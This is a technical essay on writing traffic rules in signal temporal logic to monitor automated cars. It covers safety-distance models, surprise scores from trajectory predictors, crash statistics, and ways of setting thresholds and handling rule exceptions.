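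A defender of RSS can reply that it was only meant as a minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they aim to find the "minimal requirements that every self-driving car must satisfy". Hekmatnejad and colleagues likewise treat the rules as limits on a car's behaviour and let engineers design any controller that stays within them.

This is a fair defence of RSS, but it doesn't help someone who wants to monitor for baffling behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to permit agile driving partly because overly defensive driving "inevitably would confuse other human drivers". But RSS doesn't require agile driving, so a hesitant car can satisfy it too.

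### Making other people brake

Instead of assuming what others expect, a monitor could look at what they have to do. The Vienna Convention defines giving way like this. A driver who must give way may not start or continue a manoeuvre if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. The definition mentions no beliefs, and abrupt changes appear in a trace. A first attempt at a formula for a car *v* with priority might be:

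G ((v has priority ∧ ego pulls out) → ¬F≤3s (v brakes or swerves abruptly))

A program can check this if "abruptly" means harder than 2 m/s², but it will get some cases wrong. Like the German junction predicate for causing another vehicle to brake, the formula doesn't account for why the other driver braked. If the ego vehicle pulls out 150 m ahead of a car whose driver then brakes hard for a dog, the monitor flags the ego vehicle. The monitor can also miss violations. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out much too close to a car whose driver is looking at her phone and doesn't brake, and the cars miss each other by half a metre. The monitor reports no violation because nobody braked or swerved.

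The formula leaves out two parts of the definition. The manoeuvre has to *force* the other driver to react, so somebody must judge what caused the braking. The definition also covers a manoeuvre that *might* force a reaction, so it counts even if an inattentive driver fails to react.

An engineer can deal with both by calculating how hard the other driver would *need* to brake. Suppose a car with priority is travelling at 14 m/s and is 35 m from the junction when the ego vehicle pulls out, and the ego vehicle takes 4 seconds to clear. At a steady speed the other car would cover 56 m in that time, so it must lose 21 m. Braking at a constant rate *a* for 4 seconds saves 8*a* metres, so it has to brake at about 2.6 m/s². The rule becomes:

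G (ego pulls out → braking needed by v ≤ 2)

The ego vehicle fails whether or not the other driver was paying attention. In the dog example, a car 150 m away does not need to brake, so the ego vehicle passes. This is much better than waiting to see who brakes, but it reintroduces a fixed assumption that the other car would otherwise have kept its speed. If that car was about to turn off before the junction, the ego vehicle was not in anyone's way.

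The word "abruptly" is also essential. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a stricter rule, under which a careful driver never affects anyone else, because it is over-cautious. A car that changed lanes only when nobody would have to adjust would block traffic. Their standard for junctions is more lenient than the treaty's, since it would let a car without priority merge as long as the car with priority can stop in time. In the example, a driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within 31.5 m, so she could stop in time, but only by braking abruptly.

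### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A program that predicts traffic can help judge what caused the braking. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, use one to estimate how much a car influences others. They first have the program predict where the other road users in a recorded scene will go. They then replace the last few seconds of the car's movement with a different manoeuvre taken from the recordings, such as a turn or a lane change, and predict again. If the predictions for the others change a lot, the car has a strong influence on them.

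To test the measure, five people each compared 1,000 pairs of scenes and chose the more interactive scene in each pair. A model trained on their choices then ranked all the scenes in the validation data. The best version of the measure had a rank correlation of more than 0.82 with that ranking. Simple rules based on distance, speed or time to collision had correlations below 0.3, so closeness alone is a poor guide to whether cars are affecting each other.

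A monitor could use the same idea for giving way. It would replace the ego vehicle's manoeuvre with waiting and check whether the program still predicts that the other car brakes. If the program's input includes the dog, it should predict braking either way, and the monitor can conclude that the ego vehicle did not violate the rule.

But the people in the test judged how much the cars interacted, not who was at fault. Cars at a junction also influence each other. A car with priority that drives straight on makes the others wait, so removing it from the scene would change their behaviour a great deal, although it did nothing wrong. The monitor therefore still needs the right-of-way rule to decide which influence matters. Ding and colleagues found that unstable predictions caused most of their measure's false positives, so an alarm could also reflect an error in the predictor.

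### Giving surprise a number

A predictor can also represent the expectation more directly. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) used a Waymo neural network, trained on recorded traffic, to predict the probabilities of where a road user will be next. The predictions are based on the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of other road users. A movement is surprising if the network gave it a low probability beforehand.

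The simplest score is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a car is approaching a green light, and the predictor gives an 80% chance that it will continue, 18% that it will slow gently to turn, and 2% that it will stop hard. These percentages are invented, but the scores follow from them:

| What the car does | Probability | Surprisal | Residual Information |
|---|---|---|---|
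| Continues | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Slows gently to turn | 18% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Stops hard | 2% | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Surprise is a real-valued signal, so an engineer can add it to the trace and write an ordinary STL rule:

G (surprise < 3)

A surprisal threshold of 3 flags anything with a probability below about 5%, so the hard stop fails and the other two manoeuvres pass. None of the earlier substitutes could make this distinction, since RSS permits the stop and no give-way rule applies to it.

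Dinparastdjadid and colleagues found two faults in surprisal. First, it is above zero even for the most likely outcome. At a junction with 25 equally likely movements, each would have a probability of 4% and a surprisal of 3.2, so the rule would flag the car whatever it did. Second, surprisal depends on how finely an engineer divides up the road. Halving the size of each patch of road roughly halves the probability that the car is in any one of them, which raises every score by about 0.7.

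Their replacement, *Residual Information*, compares what happened with what was most likely:

Residual Information = ln (highest probability / probability of what happened)

The most likely outcome always scores zero. Halving the patches changes both probabilities by about the same factor, so their ratio hardly changes. At the complicated junction, all 25 movements score zero. A threshold of 3 now flags movements that are about 20 times less likely than the most likely one.

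They also proposed a measure called *Antithesis*, which compares an earlier prediction with a newer one about the same future moment. It counts only outcomes that used to seem unlikely and now seem more likely. If a car on the motorway has its indicator on, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Evidence for either is informative but not surprising, so Antithesis is designed to ignore it. Antithesis can also react earlier than the other scores, because sharp braking changes a car's predicted position before it changes its actual position much.

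The published evidence for these measures is thin. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrate them on two events recorded by Waymo cars, both chosen because they were surprising. In one, a vehicle suddenly cut in, and in the other, a vehicle stopped abruptly during a right turn. These examples show that the scores can work, but not how often ordinary driving would set off a false alarm.

The rule is also hard to read as a specification, because what it forbids depends on what a neural network has learned and could change if the network is retrained.

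### Rare manoeuvres and common offences

Like a formula learned from ordinary traffic, a surprise score can penalise rare but correct driving. If the car at the green light stopped because a child had run out from between parked cars, the stop would be correct but could still surprise the driver behind, who couldn't see her. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give a similar example, in which braking for a previously unseen pedestrian may surprise the following driver "quite profoundly".

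The score depends on the predictor's input. If the input leaves out the child, the predictor may give the stop a probability of 2%, as it would for a stop with no reason, and both stops score 3.9. If the input includes her, the predictor may give the stop 90%, and the score falls to 0.1. An engineer could run the predictor twice, once with only what the driver behind could see and once with everything the ego vehicle had detected. A high score in the first run and a low score in the second suggests that the stop was surprising to the driver behind but justified. If both scores are high, the stop was probably unjustified.

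This works only if the predictor has learned how drivers respond to children in the road, which few recordings show. The monitor's specification must also define whose surprise counts. A sudden stop on a parallel road might surprise a driver who sees it without affecting how they drive. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues say the measure needs a relevance filter but leave its details open. For identifying traffic conflicts, they suggest requiring both surprise and closeness. That would probably also suit a monitor, since it wouldn't flag a hard stop on an empty road, where there is no one to surprise.

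A predictor trained in places where most drivers speed learns to treat speeding as normal. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025), an opinion piece, responds to complaints that it is no fun to be stuck behind a Waymo that keeps to the limit. It argues that drivers have turned an "enforcement norm" into a behavioural one, because they know the police rarely ticket anyone for going slightly too fast.

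The surprise rule usually wouldn't flag a car for keeping to the speed limit, because the predictor in Waymo's examples looks only one or two seconds ahead. For a car doing 50 km/h, it predicts about 50 km/h a second later. A car that stays at 50 will therefore score close to zero, but so will one that stays at 70 in the same street, so over such short periods the measure has little to do with the speed limit.

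A car can fail the rule by changing its speed to obey the law. Suppose the limit drops from 70 to 50 km/h, and only 4% of drivers have slowed to 50 by the time they reach the sign. A car that does so has a surprisal of 3.2 and fails the rule, while a car that passes the sign at 65, as most do, satisfies it. Training the predictor only on drivers who obey the limit would fix this example.

A monitor that flags surprising behavior can also miss persistent bad driving. If a car has been weaving for ten minutes, a predictor with a long enough memory may correctly predict the next swing, so the measured surprise falls even though the car is still weaving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues avoid these problems in principle by defining good driving mainly by what road users believe others *ought* to do.

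### Do other drivers misread automated cars?

If other drivers often misread automated cars, one would expect those cars to be hit from behind when they brake. At first sight, the crash figures fit this. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents data from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, on 1,437 crashes involving light automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, at 31%, and in 97% of these the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

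*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an analysis of California's reports from 2014 to early 2017, in which most crashes were already of this kind, usually with the automated car stopped or nearly stopped. Goodall put the share of such crashes at 73% and found no apparent change in their rate since reporting began in California in 2015.

But the details fit the theory less well. In Wiacek's data, 78% of the driverless cars hit from behind had already stopped, and only 9% were slowing down. For cars with a safety driver on board and the system engaged, the figures were 68% and 17%. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) has a similar split, with the front vehicle stopped in about 33% of all 322 crashes and decelerating in about 11%.

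Some of the stopped cars may have stopped unexpectedly a moment earlier, but the categories don't separate them from cars that had been waiting at a red light for a minute. A driver who hits a waiting car probably didn't misjudge what it was about to do, and may just not have been looking.

These figures are also shares of crashes, and a share can be high because other kinds of crash are rare. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared crash rates per mile. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. The Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

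An example shows how both sets of figures can be true. Suppose human drivers have 100 such crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 20 of them. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have 32 crashes and be hit from behind in 12. The share of crashes in which the car is hit from behind nearly doubles, from 20% to 37.5%, although the number falls from 20 to 12.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people constantly misread Waymo's cars. It doesn't rule out some misreading, because the cars might do even better if they were more predictable. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied, and they had to judge from written descriptions which of the automated cars' crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Crash data also don't show more ordinary consequences, such as a driver hanging back because she can't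 tell whether the car in front is going to move.

The clearest cases of misreading come from another company, Zoox. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's automated vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software, saying it may have reacted too cautiously or wrongly predicted a collision, and braked "unnecessarily hard".

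Zoox described two of the crashes, both from April 2024, to the regulator. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist, who seems to have misjudged the car in turn, ran into it.

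A monitor's verdict on the Las Vegas crash would depend heavily on the substitute it used. Under RSS, the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping a safe distance, and the car could brake as hard as b_max for any reason. The rule on giving way doesn't apply, because the car was ahead in its own lane. A surprise measure would probably have flagged the braking if the predictor had learned that cars don't normally brake hard for a cyclist riding alongside. Zoox told the regulator that in its preliminary view neither problem was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the severity was low.

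## Setting thresholds from court rulings and recorded driving

Most of the verdicts so far have depended on numbers that somebody chose. For two cars travelling at 30 m/s, the German motorway formula with its published parameters requires a gap of about 11 m, or 0.4 seconds of travel. RSS requires about 111 m, or 3.7 seconds, if the rear car responds in 1 second, might accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s² afterwards while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². A driver following at 50 m would therefore easily satisfy the German formula but be much too close under RSS.

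The formulas differ less than their results do. With the RSS numbers, the German formula gives 86 m. The other 25 m of the RSS distance comes from its allowance for the rear car speeding up.

An engineer can get such numbers from courts, from recorded driving, or by asking people which driving they prefer.

### Numbers from courts

German law allows drivers to overtake only at a speed "substantially higher" than that of the vehicle they are passing. The traffic code gives no figure, but Esterle and colleagues cite a 2009 court ruling that set the minimum advantage for lorries at 10 km/h. They had no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for cars as well.

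The 10 km/h threshold may not carry over from lorries to cars. Suppose a lorry has to gain 90 m to overtake another lorry. If it is 10 km/h faster, that takes 32 seconds. A car might have to gain only 60 m to overtake another car, which takes 27 seconds if it is 8 km/h faster. The monitor flags the car but not the lorry, although the car blocks the left lane for less time. If the rule is meant to keep overtaking short, 10 km/h is too strict for cars.

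The engineer also has to decide when the speed advantage must exist. The formula that Esterle and colleagues print requires it from when the ego vehicle is behind the other vehicle until it is in front. Taken literally, this flags a driver who follows a lorry at 80 km/h, waits for a gap in the next lane and then passes at 110 km/h, because the driver had no speed advantage while waiting.

Most of the paper's other thresholds have no ruling behind them:

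| Threshold | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Speed advantage when overtaking | 10 km/h | Court ruling about lorries |
| Reaction time for the safe distance | 1 s | Earlier work by Rizaldi and colleagues |
| "Dense" traffic | At least 8 vehicles within 20 m | Set by the authors |
| Speeding up while being overtaken | More than 0.5 m/s² | Set by the authors |
| Distance from the end of a lane at which drivers should merge in turn | 55 m in Germany, 20 m in China | Set by the authors for each site |

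German law lets the right-hand lane move faster than the left when traffic is dense, so the threshold for density matters. Esterle and colleagues found no legal figure that a vehicle could use. They count traffic as dense when eight other vehicles are within 20 m ahead of or behind the ego vehicle. On a two-lane carriageway, that leaves about 9 m of lane per car, including the car itself, so the traffic would hardly be moving. A driver who passes on the right in heavy traffic at 60 km/h would not be exempt.

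Courts can also settle what a word covers. Esterle and colleagues cite a 1968 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice to support the view that passing a vehicle is enough to count as overtaking. Rizaldi and colleagues had defined overtaking as changing lanes, passing and returning, so the ruling also covers drivers who were in the left lane all along.

A court answers only the question in front of it, though, and for the speed advantage that question was about lorries.

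### Numbers from recorded driving

*Parametric STL* is STL with blanks. An engineer writes the form of a rule, such as

G (speed < v)

and an algorithm looks for the tightest value of v that fits the recordings. Suppose the speed limit is 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and five drivers reach top speeds of 13.1, 13.6, 14.2, 14.9 and 19.5 m/s. All five satisfy the rule if v is anything above 19.5, so the tightest fit is 19.5 m/s, give or take a rounding error.

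Raising v can only make the rule easier to satisfy, so the algorithm can halve the range at each step instead of trying every value. If it starts with a range of 0 to 40 m/s, it tries 20, which fits all the drivers, then 10, which doesn't, then 15, and so on. Nine tries narrow the range to less than 0.1 m/s.

The threshold in this example depends on one driver, who reached 19.5 m/s. Without that driver, it would be 14.9 m/s. An engineer could require the rule to fit only 80% of the drivers, which also gives 14.9 m/s, but then somebody has to justify choosing 80%.

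Sohani and colleagues applied parametric STL to their recordings from Ann Arbor to find the lowest speed limit consistent with all the recorded driving. It was 25.5 m/s (92 km/h), on a road with a posted limit of 15.6 m/s (56 km/h). They had selected the recordings only for data quality, so the data included even the worst speeding.

Most traffic there was presumably not doing 92 km/h, but a tight fit sets the threshold at the most extreme recorded behavior. That suited Sohani and colleagues, who wanted to find the limits of human driving. A monitor for good driving needs a threshold closer to what most people do.

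When a formula has several blanks, there is usually no single tightest fit. Their rule against driving too slowly at a green light has three. Suppose the distance to the intersection is fixed, and the slowest recorded speeds are 3 m/s once the light has been green for 2 seconds, 7 m/s after 5 seconds and 11 m/s after 10 seconds. Each pair of numbers gives a rule that fits the recordings tightly:

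| Time since the light changed | Minimum speed | Car doing 5 m/s, 7 seconds after the change |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 s | 3 m/s | pass |
| More than 5 s | 7 m/s | flag |
| More than 10 s | 11 m/s | pass, because the rule does not apply yet |

Sohani and colleagues found a frontier of such combinations. They didn't have to pick one, because they wanted a variety of rules for generating examples of non-human driving. An engineer writing a monitor could enforce all of them together or choose one using criteria from outside the recordings.

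One of the fitted rules for red lights requires a car to stay below 10 m/s when it is within 19.5 m of the intersection and the light has been red for more than 7.5 seconds. A car that drives straight through the red light at 9 m/s satisfies this rule. Other combinations on the frontier require lower speeds closer to the intersection, but a plain rule against crossing on red would be simpler and wouldn't need any data.

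That suggests taking numbers from the law where it has them and using recordings only for the rest. It would also help to exclude recorded drivers who break the rules that do have numbers, though this won't remove every bad habit. Few of the speeders in the German motorway recordings were also tailgaters, so a following distance fitted to the drivers who kept to the limit would still be too short.

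Recorded driving also varies by location. Esterle and colleagues found that drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time at a German merge and about 4% at a Chinese one, but they found many more violations of the rule on speed advantage in China. The roads had different layouts, so these differences may not reflect national habits, but a threshold fitted at one site could still be wrong for the other.

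### Numbers from people's choices

*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys indicating that people tend to want an automated vehicle to drive differently from how they drive themselves. If so, recordings of their own driving won't show what they want, and it makes more sense to show them two drives and ask which they prefer.

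Karagulle and colleagues turn the answers into weights on the parts of an STL formula. Each weight is a positive number that multiplies the robustness of its part. Suppose the rule for passing a pedestrian is:

G (clearance > 2 m ∧ speed < 8 m/s)

The robustness of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two parts' robustness values, after any weighting. The last column uses a weight of 3 for clearance and 0.5 for speed.

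| Drive | Clearance margin | Speed margin | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 m away at 4 m/s | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B: 5 m away at 6 m/s | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C: 1.5 m away at 2 m/s | −0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Without weights, B scores higher than A. The weights in the table reverse that order for someone who prefers A, perhaps because it is slower. The simplest way to learn such weights is to try many random sets and keep the one that matches the most answers.

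Drive C breaks the rule, so its score is negative, and it stays negative under any choice of weights because the weights are all positive. A drive that breaks the rule therefore never ranks above one that keeps it, even if the person prefers it.

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, they simulated 100 drives that kept the rules, made 50 pairs and showed them to eight people aged 25 to 35. For each person, they learned weights from 35 answers and predicted the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. The weights correctly predicted 77.0% of held-out answers for the stop sign and 91.4% for the crossing. Two standard methods that ignore the structure of the rules did about as well for the stop sign, with 75.7% and 76.7%, and slightly worse for the crossing, with 88.4% and 88.7%.

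The methods differed much more on safety. For one participant, Karagulle and colleagues paired drives that obeyed the stop-sign rule with drives that broke it. The standard methods, trained only on lawful drives, chose the lawful one in 40% and 31% of pairs. The weighted formula chose it every time because it is guaranteed to. Adding 50 such pairs to the training data raised the standard methods' figures to 87% and 100%, but didn't guarantee that they would choose the lawful drive in new pairs.

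The guarantee limits the use of this method for setting thresholds, because the 2 m and the 8 m/s stay exactly as the engineer wrote them and the weights only rank the drives that pass. An engineer could get new thresholds by also requiring a minimum score. With the weights in the table, a score of at least 1.5 means a clearance of at least 2.5 m and a speed of at most 5 m/s, so A still passes but B now fails.

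But pairwise answers can't determine the minimum acceptable score. Doubling both weights doubles every score without changing any ranking, so a score of 1.5 has no fixed meaning. A person who prefers drive A to drive B may find both acceptable or neither. To set a threshold, somebody also has to ask people which drives are good enough.

### Fewer questions and better weights

Participants found even 50 pairs tiring, so Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a program that chooses each question based on earlier answers. It picks the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. Professional racing drivers recorded 17 drives for each scenario, with prompts such as "aggressive" or "cautious". Eleven people then watched pairs of these drives from the driver's seat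 of a simulator and answered at most 12 questions per scenario.

The learned weights agreed with 94% of those answers and with 79% of the answers to further questions. The further questions were probably fairly easy, because each compared the drive that the weights ranked highest with the lowest, the middle or a random one. Deciding whether a drive is barely good enough requires telling apart drives that are much more alike.

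In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replaced the random search with an exact optimisation method. In a simulated robot task with five preferences, reversing one changed the robot's route. They present this as responsiveness, but it also means that one careless answer can change the result.

They also learned weights from the results of three Formula 1 races at Monza and used them to predict the order of the cars in a fourth. With every car included, a formula with a part for lap times ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly in both the first three races and the fourth. Without that part, the formula ordered 90.2% correctly in the first three races but only 64.7% in the fourth, because the weights fitted the first three too closely. The remedy was a better formula, which an expert has to write.

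The form of the formula also limits which preferences the weights can express. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two conditions joined by "and". Applied to passing a pedestrian, the example could compare four drives, with one wide and fast, one close and slow, and two compromises in between. The two weights can produce at most seven of the 24 possible rankings. They can't represent the preferences of a person who likes both extremes better than either compromise.

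If the engineer joins two copies of the same formula with "or", the weights can produce all 24 rankings. The longer formula still passes and flags exactly the same drives as the original. The choice between equivalent formulas therefore matters if the engineer will later learn weights.

The weights are hard to interpret. In an "and", a small weight makes a part more important, because the smaller value determines the score, but in an "or", a large weight does. In the pedestrian example, the person who cares about speed has the *lower* weight on speed.

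### Whose preferences

These studies learn separate weights for each person, which suits a car that adapts to its owner. A monitor usually needs one standard for everybody, but combining people's answers can produce a contradiction. Suppose one person ranks three drives A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scoring formula can agree with all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

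Real groups may agree more than this, and a larger sample helps to test whether they do. Karagulle and colleagues mention a study by Helou and colleagues that looked for a consensus on reasonable driving among more than 65 participants. But a consensus in one town may not apply in the next, since Mehdipour and colleagues note that even the written rules of the road can differ between localities.

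Individuals are not always consistent either. In the stop-sign study, participants answered the same 50 questions twice, and every method was worse at predicting the less consistent participants. If a person's answer about a pair changes when the question is repeated, a threshold that depends on that pair is partly due to chance.

### How close is too close for a pedestrian?

None of these sources has yet produced a good threshold for how closely and how fast a car can pass a pedestrian without alarming them.

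Esterle and colleagues left out rules involving pedestrians and cyclists, so their search of German law produced no minimum distance for passing them. Traffic recordings show how closely cars passed people, but not how those people felt. A threshold fitted tightly to the recordings would be the distance of the closest pass any driver made, which may well have been the most frightening.

The simulator study included a pedestrian, but Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues set the minimum distance to 2 by hand, presumably in metres, and participants judged the drives from the driver's seat. The formula also requires the car to stop for a moment at some point and to keep its acceleration and the rate of change of its acceleration within limits. They set the acceleration limit at 10 m/s² so that any reasonable drive would satisfy it. A car could therefore stop, speed up and pass the pedestrian 2.1 m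 away at 14 m/s without breaking the rule.

A better rule might let the required distance grow with speed:

G (passing a pedestrian → clearance > c + k × speed)

With c = 1 m and k = 0.2 seconds, a car at 5 m/s has to leave 2 m, and a car at 14 m/s has to leave 3.8 m. These values of c and k are invented. Researchers could replace them by showing people simulated passes from the kerb and asking which ones they would accept, not just which they prefer. Participants might accept closer passes than they would in the street, since the simulated car can't hit anyone, but a test with real cars could endanger them. The answers would probably also differ between a commuter who crosses the road every day and a parent holding a child's hand, and the car may not be able to tell them apart.

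## Handling exceptions and rules that conflict

A car 1.8 m wide can't pass a pedestrian at the edge of a 3 m lane with 2 m of clearance unless it crosses the lane line. If the line is solid, it has to break a rule or follow the pedestrian slowly. Better thresholds don't resolve this conflict, so whoever writes the specification has to decide when a rule stops applying or which rule takes priority.

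### Exceptions in the premise

Esterle and colleagues write every rule in the same form:

G (premise → conclusion)

Each rule is written as an implication. The premise describes the situations in which the rule applies, and the conclusion describes the behaviour it requires. Each exception in the traffic code is negated and joined to the premise with "and". When the exception holds, the premise is false and the formula is satisfied whatever the car does.

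German drivers must keep as far to the right as possible. On roads with several lanes in one direction, the code has three exceptions:

- Drivers may leave the right-hand lane if traffic is dense enough to justify it.
- In built-up areas, except on motorways, they may choose their lane freely.
- Outside built-up areas, on roads with three lanes in one direction, they may stay in the middle lane where there is a vehicle in the right-hand lane, "even if only now and then". With more than three lanes, the same goes for the second lane from the right.

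Esterle and colleagues analysed this rule but left its formula to future work. Their method would give something like:

G ((¬dense ∧ ¬(built-up ∧ ¬motorway) ∧ ¬(¬built-up ∧ three or more lanes ∧ right lane in use)) → keeps right)

Suppose a car is driving in the middle lane of a quiet, rural three-lane motorway and passes a lorry every kilometre or so. The last exception holds, so the monitor accepts this. At three in the morning, with the right-hand lane empty, no exception holds and the monitor flags the same driving. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor needs a number for "now and then", but the code doesn't give one for that or for "dense".

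The middle-lane exception also adds a duty to keep out of the left-most lane, which Esterle and colleagues write as a separate rule.

None of the three exceptions covers overtaking. On a quiet two-lane carriageway, the formula flags a driver who pulls out to pass a lorry, although the code requires drivers to overtake on the left. People understand that "as far to the right as possible" allows overtaking. The engineer has to add a fourth exception or build overtaking into the definition of "keeps right".

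Long premises are also easy to get wrong. The rule against passing on the right has this printed premise:

¬diverging lane ∧ ¬acceleration lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ ¬built-up ∨ motorway

By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the premise is true on every motorway and the exceptions for dense traffic and acceleration lanes no longer apply there. Brackets around the last two terms would fix this. The premise also omits the code's exception for deceleration lanes, unless "diverging lane" is meant to include them.

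Esterle and colleagues tested their formulas on recorded traffic from one German and one Chinese merge in INTERACTION, a public dataset. The test exposed errors in their predicates, which they refined over several rounds. They don't list the errors, but they note that if nearly everyone violates a rule, its formula is probably wrong.

Errors that make a rule too lenient are harder to notice, because each added exception lets more driving pass. One rule requires a safe distance to the car behind when changing lanes. About one in four lane changes broke this rule, but it had almost no violations when measured over the whole recording instead of only during lane changes.

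### A conflict in the traffic code

Some conflicts have no exception to settle them. The German traffic code gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way. It also requires a "zipper merge" where a lane ends, meaning that drivers in the continuing lane must let drivers from the ending lane join in turn. Esterle and colleagues point out that the code does not make the zipper merge an exception to right of way, and they consider the two rules contradictory.

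The zipper rule and the rule that gives the continuing lane right of way bind different drivers, so both are satisfied if the driver in the continuing lane makes room. If she closes the gap instead, she breaks the zipper rule, but under the other rule she has only used her right of way. Courts have held that the merging driver may not force his way in, and after a crash the blame is often shared.

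An engineer could add "no lane is ending" to the premise of the right-of-way rule, or "not joining a main carriageway" to the premise of the zipper rule. Either change makes the specification consistent, but the driver who closed the gap is at fault under the first and not under the second. Logic alone can't determine which change is right, and Esterle and colleagues want a future version of the traffic code to clarify it. The conflict didn't arise in their test because they wrote a formula only for the zipper merge. About 1% of vehicles violated that formula at the German site and just over 2% at the Chinese one.

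### Why the list of exceptions never ends

Common sense allows an open-ended range of exceptions to traffic rules, while traffic codes list only a fixed number. A driver may reasonably cross a solid line to get round a stalled van, a fallen cyclist or a burst water main, or because a police officer waves them across. Most of these exceptions have exceptions of their own, such as when a lorry is coming the other way. Artificial intelligence researchers call the difficulty of listing them all the qualification problem.

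The circumstances can also occur together. Ten circumstances that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and the right behaviour in one combination may not follow from the right behaviour in the others. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) call listing every combination of conflicting rules "cumbersome and often intractable" in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*.

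A broader exception shortens the list of exceptions but causes missed violations. "Unless there is an object in the lane" covers a branch or a horse, but it also excuses a driver who swerves across the line for a plastic bag. "Unless there is a good reason" covers every case, but a monitor can't measure whether a reason is good.

### What "unless" means

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) studies exceptions that have exceptions. In its example, a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot should leave them closed and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it should open them after all.

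They argue that "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will miss it if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add "though she may join remotely" without contradiction. Likewise, "keep right unless traffic is dense" leaves open what drivers should do in dense traffic. A clause beginning with "in which case" can specify this.

Applied to a solid line, the form might be: do not cross, unless something blocks the lane, in which case go round it, unless a vehicle is oncoming, in which case wait. Troquard and colleagues' method turns this into three ordinary rules:

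- solid line ∧ ¬blocked → do not cross
- solid line ∧ blocked ∧ ¬oncoming → go round
- solid line ∧ blocked ∧ oncoming → wait

Each new exception adds a rule that repeats all the earlier conditions, so the total length grows roughly with the square of the number of exceptions. A chain of ten exceptions produces 76 conditions. A computer can handle that many easily, but someone must first write the ten exceptions.

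Leaving out the "in which case" half can produce a wrong verdict. In 2023 Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, formalised the duty to stop at a red light, with an exception for letting an emergency vehicle through. They put the exception in the conclusion:

G ((at intersection ∧ red light) → ((stop line ahead ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority vehicle behind ∧ crosses stop line)))

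They tested the formula on two versions of a scenario. In the original, the ego vehicle crosses the stop line to make way for an emergency vehicle. In the altered version, it stays put and the emergency vehicle runs into it. They class the altered version as a violation, but the printed formula accepts it, because the car is stopped with the stop line ahead of it, which satisfies the part before the "or". The formula permits the car to make way but doesn't require it to. Two rules would fix this, one requiring the car to stop when no priority vehicle is behind it and another requiring it to make way when there is one.

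Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average. Manas and Paschke suggest running the exception checks only when something makes them relevant, such as a priority vehicle or a pedestrian.

### Rules that hold by default

People apply a rule without first checking a list of exceptions, and change their minds if something unusual turns up. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seeing a car move along a road. We assume that there is a driver inside, and drop the assumption if we learn that the car is a robotaxi. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Logicians call reasoning that does allow it *defeasible*, meaning that a default rule holds unless something defeats it.

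Answer-set programming is a way of running such rules on a computer. A program consists of statements of the form "A if B and not C", where "not C" means that the program cannot derive C. AUTO-DISCERN uses answer-set programming to choose driving actions. In effect, its rule for moving to the left lane is to change lanes if there is a reason to, the situation is not abnormal, and nothing rules the change out. An obstacle within 20 m is a reason, and traffic in the left lane rules the change out.

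A monitor could use the same form:

- violation if the car crosses a solid line and is not excused
- excused if a stalled vehicle blocks the lane
- excused if a cyclist has fallen in the lane

An engineer can add a new excuse at the end without changing the main rule. Temporal logic can offer much the same convenience if the rule's premise includes a predicate called "excused", whose definition engineers can extend with each new excuse. With either approach, someone still has to think of each excuse.

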